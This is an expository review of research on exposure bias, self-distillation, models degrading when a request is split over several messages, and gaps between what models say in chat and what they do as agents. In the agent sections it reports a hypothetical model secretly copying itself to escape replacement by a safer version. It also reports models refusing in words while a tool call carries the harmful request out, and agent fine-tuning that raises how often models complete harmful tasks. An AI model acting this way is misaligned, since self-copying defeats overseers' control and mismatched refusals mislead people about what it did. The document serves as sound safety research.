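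### The reference answer in training, the model's own answer in use

In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each response token after reading the reference answer up to that point, even where it would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the model is in use, there is no reference answer, so it reads its own tokens.

Suppose a worked solution includes the step 17 × 6 = 102. In training, the model always reads "102" before it predicts the next step, even if it gave "112" a higher probability. In use, it may write "112" and then have to continue from a wrong number, which the reference solutions never contain. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) calls this mismatch exposure bias.

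With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, a run of 100 steps has a chance of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of staying clean. How much harm a slip does depends on what the model does afterwards. In the worst case, every later step goes wrong too. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a slip per step, the chance of having slipped by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$, so the expected number of wrong steps in a run of $T$ steps is at most

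$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\varepsilon = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

When one slip leads to more wrong steps, the total number of wrong steps can grow with the square of the run's length. Ross and colleagues analysed this compounding in 2011 for imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert's actions, and *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a quadratic worst case for language models. The 2026 paper states its bound for the distance between two models' distributions over whole texts. A quadratic bound is looser than necessary for that distance, because if each step has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of a slip, the chance that a text of $T$ steps contains any slip is at most $T\varepsilon$, which grows only in proportion to length. The square comes from counting every wrong step after the slip.

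The quadratic result assumes a low error rate only on the expert's contexts, so it allows for a model that is always wrong once it has left them. A model that sometimes corrects its mistakes makes far fewer errors. The table gives the expected number of wrong steps with a 1% chance of a slip at each step, for a model that never recovers and for one that has a 20% chance of recovering at each later step.

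| Length of run | No recovery | 20% chance of recovery per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 steps | 37 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 steps | 901 | 47 |

If a model can recover from its mistakes, the number of errors in a long run grows roughly in proportion to the run's length. Real models are unlikely to be as bad as the worst case, because pretraining text contains many corrections and long written-out reasoning can teach a model to go back after a mistake, but how close they come to the worst case has to be measured.

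### Training on the model's own outputs

One remedy is on-policy distillation, which Xu and colleagues tested on scientific papers. A student model writes its own responses, and a teacher model guides it through them. If the student writes "112", the training data then include a context containing "112" and the teacher's prediction of what should come next.

The teacher is usually a stronger model, but Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used the same model in both roles. The teacher reads the question $x$ and a demonstration $c$ of a good answer, while the student reads only the question. Training reduces the difference between their predictions on text $y$ that the student wrote:

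$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

(In practice they used a variant with the two distributions exchanged at each token, because it worked better.)

They taught Qwen2.5 7B about natural disasters that happened after its original training ended. The model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly with this method and 80% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On questions that depended on the new facts without mentioning them, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, the scores were 98% and 80%.

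Shenfeld and colleagues attribute such advantages to the mismatch between training and use. This explanation seems doubtful for the disaster questions, since short factual answers leave little room for errors to build up. A comparison on a tool-use task gives better evidence. Training the student on a fixed set of the teacher's outputs worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, but consistently worse than training it on its own outputs with the same teacher. The source of the training text therefore matters, though the reason could be that a model changes less when it trains on text it was already likely to produce.

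The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long. With a three-billion-parameter model, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning because the model was too poor at learning from the demonstrations to be a useful teacher. Student models sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from a teacher that had been given a text, and used them when they had no text themselves.

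Other work suggests that a model does not always need to train on its own outputs. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that training on text written by the teacher models, with well-chosen settings, recovered the teachers' abilities about as well as on-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own outputs.

### One request spread over several messages

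A conversation also contains whole replies that the model wrote before it knew what the user wanted. Laban and Hayashi measured the effect (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025) with 600 requests from existing benchmarks, covering Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school mathematics, captions for tables, and summaries of about 20 documents. They split each request across several messages. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

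Laban and Hayashi ran each request ten times with each of 15 models, in three forms: the original request, its pieces as a list in one message, and its pieces spread over a conversation. In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Spreading the pieces over a conversation lowered scores by 39% on average. Models given the list kept 95.1% of their original performance, so neither the rewording nor lost information can explain much of the drop. The test was also lenient, because a conversation ended successfully as soon as any attempted answer was correct.

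Every model got worse on every task, including the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

Laban and Hayashi divided the loss into ability and reliability. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on a request, and unreliability by the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. However, four of the six tasks were pass or fail, and these measures can hide a loss of ability on such tasks. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs of one form and six of the ten runs of the other, its ability score is 100 both times and its unreliability goes from 0 to 100. The whole loss then counts as unreliability, even if the model had a lower chance of success in every run. The results do show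 that models could often still solve the split problems in some runs.

In many of the bad runs, the model answered before it had all the information. After hearing that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, a model might answer three hours. When it later learns that some of the snowballs melt, it should change its answer to five hours, but models tended to build on their first attempt instead of starting again.

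Repeating the whole request in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when the same list of pieces was the only message. The final message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the score. Removing most of the randomness from both sides' word choices still left a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs.

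### Newer models and rival explanations

The drop has become smaller in newer models. Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of test on two newer models and three older ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o and 0.224 for Qwen3 14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete requests, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost less.

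Li and colleagues tested how much of this came from the models' own replies by replacing every earlier reply in a finished conversation with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovered only about a seventh of the average loss. Scores rose by 0.223 on calls to software tools but fell by 0.133 on programming, where earlier drafts were probably useful. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall. Padding the replacement text to the length of the original replies made almost no difference on the conversations where they tried it, so the benefit didn't come from a shorter prompt.

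On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 50.9% of the failed conversations into successes and 14.7% of the successful ones into failures. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because when the researchers repeated 60 edits of single replies, chosen for their large effects, only 71.7% gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

A model's own errors therefore seem to explain only part of the loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the root cause is a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. Early answers could still do harm under this account, because a wrong guess about the user's meaning stays in the conversation. According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), splitting up a question also changes which documents a retrieval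 system finds, even if the meaning stays the same.

### Training a model to ignore its early answers

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, tested the effect of an earlier mistake more directly. They gave Qwen3 8B complete mathematics problems and inserted a wrong solution as if the model had already given it. Its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%. When the wrong answer appeared as a hint from the user, accuracy fell to 63.1%. The two insertions also differed in format, so the comparison doesn't cleanly show whether the model's own earlier answers influence it more than the user's hints.

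They then trained the model with on-policy distillation. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model that read the complete problem in one message, while the student read the same problem spread over a conversation, including its own premature replies. Only the final answer counted in the loss, because the student gave the earlier replies before it had all the information. After training on about 6,000 mathematics conversations, accuracy on split problems rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, and accuracy on complete problems stayed at 90.2%. With the wrong solution inserted, the model now scored 89.3%.

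The model also improved on tasks outside the training data. On split requests for code, database queries, tool calls, captions and summaries, its average score rose from 36.9 to 49.8. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to rely on what the user provided.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations gave no improvement on split mathematics problems, but raised the average on the other tasks to 46.1. Most of the transfer to those tasks therefore didn't depend on training with the model's own final answers. Including split conversations in the training data may have been enough. The experiment didn't cover users who change their minds or never give all the details, as some do in real conversations.

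### From answers to actions

An agent needs a scaffold, the software that feeds the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Developers often test a model's safety without a scaffold, by describing a situation and asking the model what it would do. In one such test, TrustLLM, the model is given the role of a babysitter and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

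In March 2026, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argued that such answers don't measure how safe an agent is. Reading them as a measure of safety requires two assumptions:

- Scaffold-generalisation: the model's answers to descriptions carry over to what it does in real situations when a scaffold lets it act.
- Situation-generalisation: its behaviour carries over across the relevant real situations.

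They concentrate on scaffolds, which they consider the more neglected problem. In their example, a questionnaire tells the model that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow, and asks whether it will secretly copy itself. An agent in the same situation would have to notice the news of its replacement in an email, among lunch plans and office chatter. Nobody would point out that it faced a moral choice, and making the copy would take a series of ordinary-looking commands. A scaffold also lets the agent respond to the results of its actions, plan over many steps and keep a memory.

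Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young extend the argument to training. Preference training mostly compares short text responses, so the behaviour it teaches has to generalise in the same two ways. Training inside a scaffold would help, but a developer can't train on every scaffold its customers build. In one experiment they cite, standard preference training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

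They call their evidence preliminary, but their argument shows that one can't assume agents will act as the model's answers suggest. Questionnaires may still be useful, because a test can rank models correctly even if every agent behaves worse than its model's answers suggest.

Models that refuse a request in chat may still carry it out through tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that all six models it tested sometimes refused a request in words while making a tool call that carried it out. There were 219 such cases even with a system message that stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat with tool use on 2,304 prompts and found that, for up to 66% of the requests a model refused in chat, its behaviour with tools did not match the refusal. A model's refusal rate in chat was also a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. This casts some doubt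 on whether questionnaires can even rank models, though a ranking is hard to assess with only five models.

In four of the five models, the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. But restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so a weak signal can't be the main reason for most of those calls.

### Harmless agent tasks and harmful requests

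Developers also fine-tune chat models to make them better agents. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes the models less safe when the training tasks are harmless. They trained three open models on web navigation and, separately, on solving tasks by writing code. They trained GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash only on the coding tasks. The training data were ordinary demonstrations of completed tasks.

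The table shows what the models did with harmful tasks before and after this training. The last column gives the remaining cases, which were presumably mostly failed attempts.

| Model and type of task | Refused | Carried out | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 32% → 8% | 24% → 62% | 44% → 30% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 3% → 5% | 27% → 54% | 70% → 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3% → 13% | 14% → 57% | 83% → 30% |
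| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 15% → 3% | 43% → 66% | 41% → 31% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 14% → 1% | 63% → 72% | 23% → 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 6% → 3% | 58% → 86% | 36% → 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 40% → 37% | 30% → 42% | 30% → 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 20% → 3% | 50% → 78% | 30% → 19% |

Every model carried out more harmful tasks after training. Hahm and colleagues describe this as a consistent loss of safety, with fewer refusals, but GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often on the web. (All the web percentages are multiples of 1/63, so GLM's increase in refusals is probably a single task.) These two models carried out more harmful tasks because they failed less often. Llama's increase on the web was 38 percentage points, with 24 from fewer refusals and 14 from fewer failures.

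An agent that can do more harm is more dangerous, whatever the reason. But if it does more harm only because it has become more competent, its training hasn't necessarily made it less likely to refuse.

Where refusals did fall, it was probably because the training data contained no harmful requests, so a model that always acts fits the data as well as one that refuses when it should. Before training, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". After training, the model gave much higher probabilities to opening words that start an action.

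### Unfamiliar context, later training and harder tasks

A model may behave badly in a long conversation or agent run because the context is unfamiliar, because later training has overwritten what it learned, or because the task is harder. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

To test the effect of context, researchers must keep the weights and the request fixed and change only the setting. The comparisons between chat and tool calls come close to this, as does the test in which GPT-4o did worse when an earlier conversation preceded the complete list of pieces. These results show that the setting matters, but not whether it was out of distribution for the models' tuning data.

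Showing that further training has overwritten a behaviour requires the same test before and after that training. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, performance on each skill fell quickly once training moved to the next. The tests hadn't changed, so neither an unfamiliar context nor a harder task can explain the loss. Training on the model's own outputs largely prevented it. Llama's loss of refusals after agent training is also consistent with overwriting, since the harmful tasks were the same before and after.

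Difficulty is the easiest of the three to overlook. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-up questions, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. But the follow-up may be a harder question. Attributing the drop to the conversation would require a comparison that puts the same follow-up and the necessary background into a single message. Long agent tasks have the same problem, because more steps give an agent more chances to fail even when its training data contained similar runs.

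The right prompt can also bring back overwritten behaviour. Hahm and colleagues searched automatically for short phrases to open an agent's responses. The best ones raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on coding tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by only 1.8 points. The agents must therefore still have been able to tell many harmful requests from harmless ones.

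Some refusals carried over without such help. GPT-4o-mini refused 40% of the harmful code tasks before agent training and 37% after, while its success on harmless tasks rose from 41% to 70%. Gemini improved about as much on harmless tasks but lost most of its refusals. The reason for the difference is unclear, because neither company has published the data it used to train its model to refuse.
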